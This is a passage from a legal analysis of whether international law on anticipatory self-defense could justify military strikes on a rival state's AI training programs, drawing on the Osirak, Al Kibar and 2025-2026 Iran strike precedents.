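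Each reading has a weakness. If "inherent" preserved the whole of the older right, the drafters had little reason to mention an armed attack. But they did not write "only if" an armed attack occurs, and the equally authoritative French text refers to a state that is "the object" of armed aggression, a phrase that more easily fits an attack still on its way. The International Court of Justice has not settled the matter. In 1986 and again in 2005, it expressed no view on imminent attacks because the states before it had not claimed to be acting against one.

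Lawyers have therefore looked to what governments do and say, and have arrived at four main positions, which differ in how much must have happened before a state may use force. The labels for these positions are unreliable, since some writers call a strike "pre-emptive" that others would call "preventive".

### No force before the attack begins

On the strictest view, a state may use force in self-defense only once the attacker has started an armed attack, though it need not wait for the damage. *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law* (Graham, 2024), a restatement of the law by an international group of experts, allows force once an attacker begins specific conduct that will culminate in the harm, such as launching a missile. The defender may shoot at the missile or the launcher.

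Deeks lists Ian Brownlie, Louis Henkin and Philip Jessup among the scholars who took the strict view. Mary Ellen O'Connell of the University of Notre Dame holds it today. She told Mekay (2025, *Airstrikes on Iran*) that pre-emptive strikes are always unlawful without Security Council authorization. Graham reads Germany's 2021 statement on cyber operations as taking a similar view, because Germany rejected strikes on a prospective attacker "who has not yet initiated an attack".

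This rule is attractive because outsiders can usually tell whether an attack has begun. It also keeps disputes about future threats in the Security Council and prevents two states that fear each other from racing to strike first. The best objection is that a government may have to accept a first attack that it could have prevented and that might leave it unable to respond. Few governments would comply, and Deeks describes the strict view as a minority position.

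### Force against an attack close in time

The second position allows force when a specific attack is about to start. The defender must be virtually certain who will attack, where and when, and must have no time to try anything other than force. This is the ordinary meaning of "imminent" and the usual modern reading of the *Caroline* formula.

France accepts self-defense against a sufficiently serious cyberattack that is about to happen "in an imminent and certain manner", but rejects preventive self-defense. A panel of senior figures appointed by the UN secretary-general endorsed a similar rule in 2004, concluding that long-established law allows a threatened state to take proportionate military action if an attack is imminent and nothing else would deflect it.

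Scholars often cite Israel's destruction of Egypt's air force in June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops on the border and closed the Straits of Tiran. Israel faced little criticism at the UN, but its initial claim to the Security Council that Egyptian forces had moved first weakens the case as a precedent.

Waiting until an attack is close gives diplomacy more time and makes mistakes less likely, because the adversary's intentions are more likely to be clear by then. The objection is that how soon an attack will come can be a poor guide to whether force is needed. In his 2017 lecture *The Right of Self-Defence Against Imminent Armed Attack in International Law*, George Brandis, then Australia's attorney general, gave the example of terrorists who have hidden bombs that they can detonate from abroad. They usually stop making phone calls at some unknown point before an attack, and they have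 just stopped. A government that had to know the attack was minutes away before using force could never act.

### Force at the last window of opportunity

Under the third position, a state may use force against an adversary that has the capability to attack and has decided to do so, if waiting any longer would leave the state unable to defend itself effectively. This applies even if the attack is still weeks or months away. Michael Schmitt of the *Tallinn Manual* has been one of the position's main proponents.

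Governments have mostly reached this position through the Bethlehem principles. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published them in 2012 after discussions with government lawyers from several countries. The eighth principle lists factors for judging whether an attack is imminent:

- the nature and immediacy of the threat;
- the probability of an attack;
- whether the attack would be part of a continuing pattern of armed activity;
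- its likely scale, and the harm it would cause if nobody stopped it;
- the likelihood of later chances to act effectively with less collateral harm.

The list is not exhaustive. A government can find an attack imminent without knowing exactly where it will fall, provided it has a "reasonable and objective basis" for that conclusion. The United States endorsed the principle in 2016, and Britain and Australia did so in 2017.

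Both countries attached limits that matter for AI. In *Attorney General's speech at the International Institute for Strategic Studies*, Jeremy Wright endorsed the factors on Britain's behalf for attacks by non-state actors such as Islamic State, and said officials should ask whether they face their "last clear opportunity" to act. But he denied that Britain would use force "to prevent a threat from materialising in the first place". Brandis applied the last-window test more generally, but only to an attacker "clearly committed to launching an armed attack". In Deeks's illustration of the line, a state could bomb a store of nuclear weapons if it had concrete intelligence that the owner was about to hand weapons to terrorists, but not because it feared the owner might do so someday.

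This flexible standard is probably not the law for all states. O'Meara (2022), in *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks*, doubts that it has become customary law, and Graham finds no agreement on the relevant factors even among states that accept anticipatory self-defense. O'Meara argues that imminence of this kind is a stand-in for necessity, the requirement that force be the only reasonable option left. Oakley (2020) also treats necessity as the key question and imminence as one factor in answering it. Just Security's *The United Kingdom's "Modern Law of Self-Defence"* criticizes Wright's speech for failing to distinguish two very different meanings of imminence and leaving Britain's position less clear than before.

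A deeper objection is that the window depends partly on the defender's own weapons. A state whose missiles cannot penetrate reinforced concrete loses its chance earlier than a state whose missiles can. On a simple version of the test, it would also gain the right to strike earlier, even though the adversary had behaved identically toward both.

### Preventive force

The fourth position allows a state to act against a serious danger even if nobody knows whether, when or where an attack will come. The best-known statement is the 2002 US National Security Strategy, which reserved a right to use force first even if the time and place of the enemy's attack were uncertain. The Bush administration argued that terrorists and hostile states with weapons of mass destruction could strike with little or no warning, and that a government could do little to protect its people once an attack was under way.

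O'Meara finds almost no state practice supporting force against non-imminent threats, except from Israel and, for some years, the United States, and notes that by 2016 the United States appeared to require an imminent attack again. A few scholars accept preventive force because they think the Charter's rules no longer function. Graham considers force against a non-imminent threat unlawful under both the Charter and customary law, because the state using it can point only to a rival's presumed intent and means, not to conduct that suggests an attack is coming.

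The 2004 UN panel gave the best objection to preventive force. A state with good arguments and good evidence for preventive action should take them to the Security Council, which can authorize it. If the state acts alone, every other state can claim the same right. As the panel put it, "Allowing one to so act is to allow all." The Bush administration's fear of a sudden and devastating attack was reasonable, but India and Pakistan, like many other pairs of rivals, could claim the same fear of each other.

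The International Court of Justice came close to this view in 2005, in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*. Uganda had sent troops deep into Congo, partly to keep hostile groups from exploiting a power vacuum. The Court described the security needs in Uganda's military document as "essentially preventative". It held that Article 51 does not allow a state to use force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond the article's strict limits, and said that a state could turn to the Security Council instead. Because the Court did not address imminent attacks, the judgment does not decide between the first three positions, but it is hard to reconcile with the fourth.

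### Necessity and proportionality

In addition to the timing requirement, customary law requires that force in self-defense be necessary and proportionate. Many lawyers trace these two conditions to Webster's letters.

Force is necessary only if peaceful means will not stop the attack. In the Nicaragua case, the Court held that American operations failed this condition because they began months after El Salvador had repulsed the main rebel offensive, when the chief danger had passed. Before an attack, this condition requires a state to try whatever else might work in the time available. Graham suggests that in cyber cases, better defenses on the victim's own networks may be enough. A state worried about a foreign AI program would have to explain why it could not protect its networks, negotiate inspections or cut off the supply of chips. This is harder to explain when more time remains before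 the feared attack.

Proportionality limits force to what is needed to stop the attack. The response does not have to match the attack in size or use the same weapons, so a state may answer a cyberattack with missiles if nothing milder would work. But the International Court of Justice doubted that Uganda needed to seize airports and towns hundreds of kilometers from its border to stop cross-border raids. If a cyber operation could halt a dangerous training run without hurting anyone, a missile strike that killed twelve staff would be neither necessary nor proportionate.

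Proportionality is almost impossible to apply to preventive force, because there is no particular attack to measure the response against. A government that bombed a data center to avoid ever being dominated by a rival would have the same reason to bomb the replacement, the chip factories, and the next generation of data centers.

### A training run that ends in 90 days

Suppose a government learns that a rival's largest training run will finish in 90 days. The rival's armed forces expect to start using the model in 12 months, but nobody there has planned an attack. Builders will soon finish reinforcing the data center, after which the government's missiles could no longer destroy it. The government's generals want to strike now.

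Under the strictest position, a government cannot use force in self-defense against a rival that is training an AI model. The rival is running a computation on its own territory, which will not lead to an attack unless someone later decides to use the finished model as a weapon. That use might be an armed attack, depending on its effects, and the government could respond to it then.

The answer is the same under the second position. The 90-day deadline marks the end of a computation, and military use follows about nine months later. Even then, the first uses might be logistics or intelligence analysis, which are not attacks. Karnavas, in *The Israeli Strike on Iran*, defends Israel's 2025 strikes but concedes that a capability "months or a year away" is not imminent by classical standards. In this example, the feared attack has no date because nobody has decided to carry it out.

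The third position is harder to apply because the chance to use missiles is running out. Under the Bethlehem factors, that closing opportunity and the scale of the possible harm favor a strike. The 12-month delay, the lack of any plan, and the absence of a continuing pattern of armed attacks weigh against one. A strike fails Brandis's version of the test outright because the rival is not committed to attacking. O'Meara also requires a positively identified future attack and excludes latent threats, however grave.

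The generals may also have misjudged how long they have to act. Once the walls are reinforced, missiles would no longer work, but sabotaging the power supply or negotiating over how the rival will use the model still might. The end of training may be a more important deadline than the end of construction, because once training ends, the developers could copy the model to other sites, and a strike on the original building would not remove it. If so, the generals have up to 90 days to try other means, though some may stop working sooner.

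Only the fourth position clearly permits the strike. Under it, the "attack" is whatever the rival might one day do with the model, and the generals infer the rival's intention from their assumption that a state with a decisive advantage will use it. Even the 2002 strategy would have to be extended to cover this case, since it concerned weapons of mass destruction in the hands of terrorists and "rogue" states. The rival could also use the same reasoning to justify a strike on the government's own AI program.

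The closest support for treating the building of a capability as an armed attack in itself comes from the first years of the nuclear age. Graham cites a 1946 American report, co-written by Robert Oppenheimer, which proposed that "armed attack" should cover certain preliminary steps toward dropping an atomic bomb. Later that year, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission suggested that a grave violation of atomic controls might give rise to the right of self-defense. But that suggestion presupposed an international system of controls, which states never set up. Building bombs therefore did not become an armed attack, and the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all went on to build them. States have no treaty on training runs either, so the argument is weaker still for AI.

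The answer is much the same if the feared danger is loss of control over an AI system. The harm might begin as soon as training ends, or earlier, without any military order. This seems to meet the requirement that an attack be close in time, but it makes the attacker harder to identify. The rival government does not intend any harm and may be the first victim. Some states accept that terrorists and other non-state actors can commit armed attacks, but Graham defines a non-state actor as a person or group of persons, which an AI system is not. Similarly, few lawyers would call the escape of a virus from a foreign laboratory an armed attack, although neighboring states would have a serious grievance.

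The government would have a better case if the rival knew that its system would attack foreign networks and released it anyway. The *Tallinn Manual* discusses a comparable case, a "logic bomb", which is malicious code planted in a victim's software to activate under certain conditions. Planting it might make an attack imminent even if nobody knows when those conditions will arise. But the attacker has already chosen a victim and placed the weapon inside its systems, whereas developers who carelessly train a dangerous model on their own servers have done neither.

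### Whether the last-window test could cover AI

The most promising argument for applying the test to AI draws on reasoning about nuclear weapons. In *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* (Articles of War, 2025), Nicholas Tsagourias of the University of Sheffield argued that a state may be unable to defend itself after a nuclear strike, so a right of self-defense that began only after the strike would be meaningless. He relied partly on the Chatham House Principles, written by British-based experts in 2005. Under those principles, whether an attack is imminent depends on the nature of the threat and the chance of dealing with it effectively at any given stage. Christopher Greenwood, a former judge of the International Court of Justice, has also argued that an attack with weapons of mass destruction can count as imminent when a conventional attack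 would not.

An advanced model could raise the same problem. If it could disable nuclear forces and military networks, as Hendrycks and his co-authors fear, the victim might lose its means of defense in the first minutes of an attack. Once the developers had copied the model, no later strike could reliably destroy it. Suppose also that the victim's intelligence agencies had obtained a copy of an order from the rival's leaders to launch a disarming cyberattack as soon as the model was ready. The victim's government could then point to an attacker, an intended attack and a limited time to stop it, and could reasonably claim to meet even Brandis's version of the test months before the attack.

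The argument depends mainly on that order. Tsagourias had no equivalent order from Iran, and inferred its intentions from intelligence cited by Israel, Iranian leaders' calls for Israel's destruction, and repeated attacks by Iran and its allies. Evidence of intent would be weaker for two governments mainly competing over technology and military advantage. To justify a strike in the original example, an advocate would have to drop the requirement of commitment and argue that capability is enough because the possible harm is so great.

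Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law at the University of Amsterdam, rejected this argument in *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (Articles of War, 2025). If a state can respond to a potential attack at an indeterminate time, Gill wrote, self-defense becomes "virtually synonymous with preventive war". Even against a hostile state seeking weapons of mass destruction, Gill would require persuasive evidence that the state will be capable of a serious attack in the foreseeable future, that it has taken concrete steps to prepare one, and that nothing short of force would stop it. The rival in the example may soon have the capability, but it has taken no steps to prepare an attack, and the government has not shown that the alternatives to force have failed.

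Gill's objection is convincing, because a closing window shows very little unless the other state has committed to attack. States constantly make themselves harder to attack by digging bunkers, buying air defenses and joining alliances. If losing a chance to strike were enough to justify striking, each of these steps would justify an immediate attack by a rival. In the example, the rival may be reinforcing its data center because strategists abroad have talked about bombing it.

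The government's own preparations could also strengthen the rival's legal case. If the government moves missiles into place and sets a date before the concrete hardens, it will have planned a specific attack for a specific time. If the rival finds out, it could invoke the second, more widely accepted position and strike the launchers first.

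## Legal reactions to strikes on nuclear facilities, from Osirak to Iran

Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected one in Syria in 2007. In 2025 and 2026, Israel and the United States attacked Iran, largely over its nuclear program. The Security Council did not approve any of them. These attacks are the closest precedents for a strike on an AI program, because the attackers feared a capability that another state was still building. Other governments' reactions are the best evidence of how much preventive force states will accept, though governments had many reasons besides law for what they said.

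### Osirak, 1981

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built research reactor under construction near Baghdad. Israel claimed self-defense, arguing that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make material for atomic bombs, that diplomacy had failed, and that the two countries were already in a state of war. It also said it was running out of time, because bombing the reactor once it was operating would expose the people of Baghdad to lethal fallout. This argument is an early version of the last-window test. Walter Stoessel, the acting US secretary of state, summarized Israel's claims for senators in hearings published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981).

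Iraq relied on its record under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which all members except five recognized nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Iraq had accepted safeguards, the inspections and accounting checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that promise, and the agency had found no violation.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 487* (1981), adopted unanimously, condemned Israel's raid on Osirak as a "clear violation of the Charter of the United Nations". It noted that Iraq had complied with safeguards and that Israel had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also called the raid a serious threat to the safeguards system, told Israel to refrain from "any such acts or threats thereof", and declared that Iraq was entitled to redress. The resolution imposed no sanctions, which Iraq's foreign minister blamed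 on the United States' veto power.

More than 50 speakers took part in the debate. According to the UN Security Council record, Mexico's representative said that a state could not invoke self-defense "when no armed attack has taken place". He argued that the Charter had abolished preventive war because the doctrine let powerful states decide for themselves what counted as a threat. Uganda's representative objected to an attack based on "speculative conjecture" that Iraq might someday misuse peaceful research. Israel's representative had quoted the British jurist Humphrey Waldock, who wrote that it would be a travesty of the Charter to make a state wait for a first and perhaps fatal blow. Iraq's representative read out the words Israel had omitted, which showed that Waldock was discussing a case where UN action had proved inadequate and an attack had become "manifestly imminent" under the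 strict *Caroline* doctrine.

The United States voted for the resolution but gave a narrow reason. Its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, told the Council that Israel had violated the Charter because it "failed to exhaust peaceful means". On that reasoning, the raid might have been lawful after another year of negotiations. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) quotes a broader statement in which the United States cited the absence of any evidence that Iraq was planning an attack, and added that a state's military capacity to injure or even destroy another "cannot itself be considered a sufficient basis for the defensive use of force". This broader reason would rule out a missile strike on a data center in the dominance setting, where the rival has the capability but no plan to attack, though Kirkpatrick's might not.

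American officials were also reluctant to treat the raid as a legal matter. The day before the vote, Stoessel told senators that the issue was "political rather than legal". The Reagan administration suspended delivery of four F-16s, but had not determined whether Israel had broken the conditions on which it received American weapons.

In November 1981 the UN General Assembly went further than the Council. Its *Resolution 36/27* (1981) called the raid an "unprecedented Israeli act of aggression"; the Council had not used the word "aggression". The Assembly also asked all states to stop supplying Israel with arms. The vote was 109 to 2, with 34 abstentions, according to United Nations University's *Iraq (nuclear installations) (1981)* (2024). Israel and the United States voted against.

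A few lawyers defended the raid. The Christian Science Monitor's *A legal defense of the Israeli raid* argued that because Iraq had chosen to be at war with Israel, Israel could bomb Iraqi installations, as the Allies had bombed German refineries. Mexico's representative had already rejected that argument in the Council, saying that under the Charter "All war is illegal." The article *Israel's Air Strike Upon the Iraqi Nuclear Reactor* records its author's more unusual view in 1981 that the raid was lawful but that Israel owed Iraq compensation for the damage and the four people killed.

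Osirak is the strongest precedent against preventive strikes, but it was a fairly easy case because Iraq had a clean inspection record. The Security Council did not have to decide how to treat a raid on a state that was breaking its nuclear obligations.

### Al Kibar, 2007

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Al Kibar in eastern Syria that Israel believed was a nuclear reactor. Israel did not officially acknowledge the raid until 2018, and Syria denied that the building was a reactor. Israel offered no legal justification at the time, and few governments criticized it. In Articles of War, Terry Gill attributes the lack of outcry to secrecy on both sides, since Israel hid the operation and Syria had never reported the facility.

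As with Stuxnet, this silence is weak evidence of approval. Syria had little reason to draw attention to an undeclared reactor by seeking a Security Council debate. Other governments therefore had no Syrian complaint to support, and Israel had made no claim for them to reject. The owner of a secret AI laboratory might keep quiet about wrecked equipment to avoid similar attention.

### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

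On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, so Iran could not point to the kind of compliance record that had helped Iraq in 1981. Israel attacked the next day, hitting nuclear sites, missile forces, military commanders and nuclear scientists. On June 22 the United States struck the nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and the fighting stopped two days later.

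Israel's UN ambassador, Danon (2025), forwarded the justifications of the foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*. Sa'ar wrote that Israel was thwarting imminent missile and proxy attacks, that Iran's nuclear and missile programs were themselves an "existential and imminent threat", and that Israel was in an "ongoing armed conflict" with Iran. The letter did not mention Article 51.

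Sa'ar also called the operation "the last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons". The Bethlehem principles use similar language about the last chance to stop an attack, but Sa'ar was describing the last chance to stop a state from getting a weapon, which it might use later or never. The equivalent for AI would be the last chance to stop a rival from finishing a model, which is a much easier test to meet than the last chance to stop an attack.

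The United States invoked Article 51 in *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2025), a United Nations document. It claimed collective self-defense of Israel and said its objective was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. The letter listed decades of attacks by Iran and its allies but did not claim that another was imminent. The United States argued instead that nobody could safely assume Iran would not use a nuclear weapon. This argument is hard to reconcile with what the United States said in 1981 about military capacity. The letter answered Kirkpatrick's narrower objection by asserting that "peaceful measures were exhausted".

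Xu (2025) argues in *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* that the American claim fails because Israel was not the victim of an armed attack. Israel had used force first, and the missiles Iran fired afterward were arguably self-defense. If Israel's attack was unlawful, the United States could not lawfully join it.

Iran called the American strikes aggression. In a reply that the United Nations (2025) circulated, it said that Article 51 applies "only if an armed attack occurs", adding "only" to the Charter's text. The New Region's *Iran urges UN to ‘condemn’ Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites* (2025) reported that Iran also asked the UN to condemn the strikes and cited Resolution 487. That resolution supported Iran's complaint by condemning attacks on inspected nuclear sites, but it also relied on Iraq's good record, which did not help Iran's case.

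### The war that began in February 2026

On February 28, 2026, Israel and the United States attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Omani mediators had expected nuclear talks to continue the following week. Iran retaliated against Israel and several Arab states.

American officials gave different reasons for the war. President Trump said Iran was going to attack first. Secretary of State Marco Rubio suggested that Israel was about to strike anyway and that Iran would then retaliate against American forces, but he later backed away from this explanation. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), by the Israeli law professors Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, notes that the White House's March 2 report to Congress did not mention an imminent attack.

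The United States made its formal claim in another United Nations document, *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026). Ambassador Michael Waltz invoked both American self-defense and the collective defense of Israel. He described the war as "the latest stage in the ongoing international armed conflict" that the United States had addressed in its 2025 letter. There, the phrase referred to a conflict between Israel and Iran. By 2026 the United States was claiming to be a party to that conflict, partly because it had bombed Iran the year before. If an earlier strike can help justify a later one, a state can create its own legal basis for a war.

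Waltz also argued that any analysis of imminence must consider Iran's "decades of consistently malign foreign and domestic conduct", going back to the seizure of the American embassy in 1979. This makes imminence depend on a government's character rather than on whether an attack is coming. *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, whose author once helped draft such letters for the United States, argues that any right of self-defense from the hostage crisis expired long ago. The United States did not rely on the events of 1979 even when it fought Iran at sea in 1987 and 1988.

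Waltz wrote that Iran was expanding missile production to overwhelm air defenses and so protect its efforts to rebuild its nuclear program. He treated the protection of a program as a reason to attack it, as the generals do in the example of the reinforced data center.

### How governments responded to the attacks on Iran

Governments disagreed about both attacks, and many declined to say whether they were lawful.

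| Response | June 2025 | From February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Condemned the strikes or questioned their legality | Russia, China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | Russia, China, Spain, Italy, France |
| Supported the attackers | France and Germany (Israel's right to self-defense) | Canada, Australia, Ukraine, Albania |
| Avoided the legal question | Britain; France and Germany (on the American strikes) | Britain, Germany, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand |

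France and Germany appear twice for 2025 because their tone changed. After Israel's first attack, they reaffirmed its right to self-defense, according to an earlier article by Cohen and Shany in Just Security, *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (2025). When the United States joined in, France's foreign minister expressed "concern" and Germany's chancellor told Iran to start negotiating, according to OPB's *World reacts to U.S. strikes on Iran with alarm, caution* (2025). Britain told the Security Council that the United States "took action last night to alleviate that threat" and that British forces had not taken part, but did not say whether the action was lawful.

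In 2026 Canada and Australia gave the clearest support for the strikes on Iran. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from their prime ministers, who supported the United States "acting to prevent Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon". Neither statement mentioned an imminent attack. Both came on the first day, before the United States sent its legal explanation to the Council.

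Spain was the first European Union member to oppose the war explicitly. Its prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, rejected "the unilateral military action by the United States and Israel", according to WBHM's *Here's how world leaders are reacting to the US-Israel strikes on Iran* (2026). Italy later joined Spain in rejecting the war's legality. France also criticized the war on legal grounds but blamed Iran for the wider escalation. Russia, whose own invasion of Ukraine weakens its credibility on this subject, called the strikes "a pre-planned and unprovoked act of armed aggression", The Republic reported. The African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's retaliation.

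Three European officials commented on the attack without claiming that international law allowed it. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, openly avoided the legal question, saying that classifying the events under international law would have "relatively little effect" and that this was not the time to "lecture our partners and allies". The Dutch foreign minister said that international law "isn't the only framework". Belgium's foreign minister acknowledged that the operation did not comply with the norms but called it "justified for global security".

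At the Security Council's emergency session, Secretary-General António Guterres condemned the American and Israeli strikes as well as Iran's attacks on its neighbors (L'Orient Today, *At the UN, Tehran condemns strikes on Iran*, 2026). According to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, most Council members criticized Iran's retaliation more harshly than the attack that provoked it. Unlike in 1981, one of the attackers was a permanent member and could veto any resolution condemning the attack.

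Some of these differences follow states' interests more closely than legal principle. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates condemned Israel's attack in 2025. The law had not changed eight months later, in 2026, when Iran hit both countries, among others, in retaliation for American and Israeli strikes. Governments across the Middle East condemned the retaliation but stayed silent about the American and Israeli strikes, according to Fortune (2026).

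### The claim that the war had already begun

Cohen and Shany defended Israel's 2025 attack on Iran by arguing that it escalated a war already under way since October 2023, when groups that Iran armed and supported began attacking Israel. They accepted that an attack to prevent a distant future threat would be unlawful, even if the target had violated the NPT.

In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice accepted that a state can commit an armed attack through "substantial involvement" in sending armed groups to carry out acts grave enough to count as one. Cohen and Shany thought Iran's support for groups such as Hezbollah and the Houthis might meet this standard. Iran had also fired hundreds of missiles directly at Israel in April and October 2024, and its leaders kept threatening to do so again. Cohen and Shany argued that if all this formed a single conflict, Israel did not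 have to point to a new armed attack to justify each operation.

Israel would still have to show that its escalation was necessary and proportionate. Cohen and Shany argued for more flexibility about timing when applying these tests. They argued that a state already under attack need not wait until its enemy's escalation is imminent before acting to prevent it, because surprise offensives are a normal part of defensive wars. On their account, evidence that Iran was close to assembling a bomb could justify hitting its nuclear program in June 2025, even if a nuclear attack was not imminent.

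Critics usually object that the argument confuses *jus ad bellum* with *jus in bello*. Humanitarian law applies once an armed conflict exists, but the conflict does not give either side a right to use force. *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* gives the example of Russia and Ukraine, whose armed conflict since 2014 did not make Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 lawful.

This objection works well against the American letter of 2026, which mentions an ongoing conflict without identifying the armed attack that the United States was still repelling. It is weaker against Cohen and Shany, who rely on a continuing right of self-defense against Iran's proxies and reject the Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein's view that necessity and proportionality govern only the initial decision to use force.

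Cohen and Shany's argument is weaker on the facts. Marko Milanovic, another international lawyer, doubted that occasional missiles from Hezbollah or the Houthis could make it necessary and proportionate to bomb Iranian nuclear sites and kill Iran's military leadership. Israel's leaders had also said that they were acting to stop a future nuclear weapon. Xu quotes Michael Schmitt's view that a right of self-defense continues while hostilities are "relatively uninterrupted". Under Schmitt's test, a major change after a lull, such as targeting nuclear assets, requires a new justification. Iran and Israel had not exchanged direct attacks on the scale of 2024 for almost eight months, so the test seems to require a new justification for Israel's strikes.

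By 2026, Cohen and Shany themselves found the argument harder to make. Israel had reached ceasefires with Iran in June 2025 and with Hamas that October, and the fighting had fallen sharply. The 2025 strikes had also set back Iran's nuclear program, which weakened the case that Israel urgently needed to escalate. Israel seemed to be claiming another "last window of opportunity". If a state can claim a last window again after eight months, the test does little to limit how often it may strike.

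Schmitt also judged the 2025 and 2026 cases differently. In 2025 he was open to the view that Israel's attack was lawful anticipatory self-defense. Four days before the 2026 war, the Strauss Center's *Iran Strikes* (2026) reported that he and two colleagues had concluded that any American strike in the circumstances at the time "would (once again) violate" the ban on force. The words "once again" suggest that the three considered an earlier American strike unlawful, whatever Schmitt thought of Israel's case. His change of view is consistent with the last-window test, since the damage to Iran's program gave the attackers more time. Even he, a leading supporter of the test, did not think it covered the 2026 war.

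The American government has nevertheless kept using the argument. In April 2026 the State Department called the war "only the latest round" of an ongoing conflict, in a statement that the Jewish Virtual Library reproduced as *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). The Washington Post opinion article *America is fighting a war that Iran chose* (2026) made the same case in reply to members of Congress who said the Iranian threat was not imminent.

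None of the five hypothetical operations could be justified as part of an ongoing war, since the two states are at peace beforehand. But if a state repeatedly wrecked equipment at a rival's data centers and the rival answered in kind, either government might later describe a missile strike as the next stage of a conflict already under way. The ongoing-war argument therefore makes the lower rungs of the MAIM ladder more dangerous, because each covert operation could become part of the justification for an open attack.

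### Is a right of forcible counterproliferation emerging?

Some lawyers ask whether these attacks are creating a right of "forcible counterproliferation", a right to use force to stop a hostile state from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reactions have become milder. The Security Council condemned the Osirak raid unanimously, almost nobody criticized the bombing of Al Kibar, and in 2026 several Western governments supported a much larger attack on Iran.

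Gill argued in June 2025 that no such right was emerging. Silence and expressions of "understanding" do not count as *opinio juris*. Since lawyers widely regard the ban on force as a peremptory norm, a new exception would need the acceptance of nearly all states. Gill thought states might sometimes tolerate a carefully limited strike when negotiation was impossible, but it would still be unlawful.

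The Canadian and Australian statements of 2026 are the best evidence against Gill's position, because the two governments did not stay silent and endorsed force specifically to stop a state from getting a nuclear weapon. If many governments made similar statements and said that the law permitted the attacks, a new rule could begin to form. So far they have not. Canada and Australia supported an American action without claiming that other states could do the same. Spain, Italy, France, China and others objected, and far less opposition would be enough to prevent a change to a peremptory norm.

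The attackers have not clearly claimed such a right either. The United States invoked self-defense in 2025 and 2026 and listed many past Iranian attacks in both letters, which would be unnecessary if a nuclear program alone justified force. Waltz called Iran "a uniquely dangerous actor". A justification that depends on one government's unique record is a weak basis for a general rule, and weaker still for a strike on a commercial rival with no comparable history of violence. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is also a weak precedent, because the United States based its legal case on Iraq's breach of Security Council ceasefire terms.

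Most legal scholars have remained opposed to such strikes. Common Dreams (2026) reported that international law experts who signed a joint statement in April 2026 found "no evidence that Iran posed an imminent threat". Scholars do not make customary law, but their view matters because the governments that backed the war offered little legal argument of their own.

### Why AI programs are a harder case for an attacker

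A government that bombed a foreign AI program would have an even weaker legal case than Israel and the United States had for striking Iran. In 2025 Israel could cite Iran's membership in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency's finding that Iran was violating its safeguards obligations. In 2026 Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the UN, reminded the Security Council that it had repeatedly ordered Iran to suspend enrichment. Iran's breaches did not create a right to use force, but they helped the attackers present it as a lawbreaker. No comparable treaty limits the development of advanced AI, so a state that trained a superintelligent system on its own territory would not be violating any such obligation.

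Without inspections, no agency can clear a state accused of building a dangerous AI system or confirm its accuser's charge. Iraq, by contrast, could call on the IAEA's director general to tell the Security Council that its safeguards record was satisfactory. Bombing can also destroy existing oversight. By September 2025, Xu writes, the IAEA could no longer account for about 441 kilograms of Iranian uranium enriched to 60 percent, because Iran had blocked inspections at key sites since the attacks. If states ever agree to inspections of data centers, a strike on an inspected site would give every other government a reason to keep inspectors out.

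A state whose data center had been bombed could also cite Resolution 487, in which the Council recognized the right of all states, especially developing countries, to establish "programmes of technological and nuclear development" for peaceful purposes. The members were thinking of reactors and added a condition about preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but a government building AI for medicine or industry could reasonably claim that the principle covers its program too.

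Finally, states have not agreed on what to prohibit in an AI program. Nuclear inspectors can measure how highly uranium is enriched, and the United States could accuse Iran of enriching it beyond what civilian power stations need. But the chips that train a dangerous model can also train a harmless one or run a translation service. A government that threatened to destroy any training run above a set size would therefore have to choose the limit itself, and its rivals would have no obligation to stay below it.

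## Whether a threat to a state's survival can justify force

A government that cannot show an armed attack, even an imminent one, might argue that its survival outweighs the usual limits on self-defense. Applied to AI, the argument has four steps:

1. Superintelligence could end a state's independence or humanity's existence.
2. A state that waited for an attack could no longer defend itself.
3. The law cannot require a state to accept its own destruction.
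4. A state may therefore use preventive force against a program that might produce superintelligence.

The first step combines two dangers that lead to different conclusions. MIRI (2026), a research institute that wants an international halt to work on superintelligence, thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. If so, the danger comes from the technology, whoever owns it. A state that bombed a foreign data center to save humanity and then resumed its own training runs would undermine its own reason for attacking.

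A rival's attempt to dominate a state through AI threatens that state's survival only if it succeeds, and even then the state may survive. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union kept its independence and built its own bomb. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect advanced AI to give a more complete advantage because it could neutralize the other side's weapons. They may be right, but a government that attacked for this reason would be acting on a forecast.

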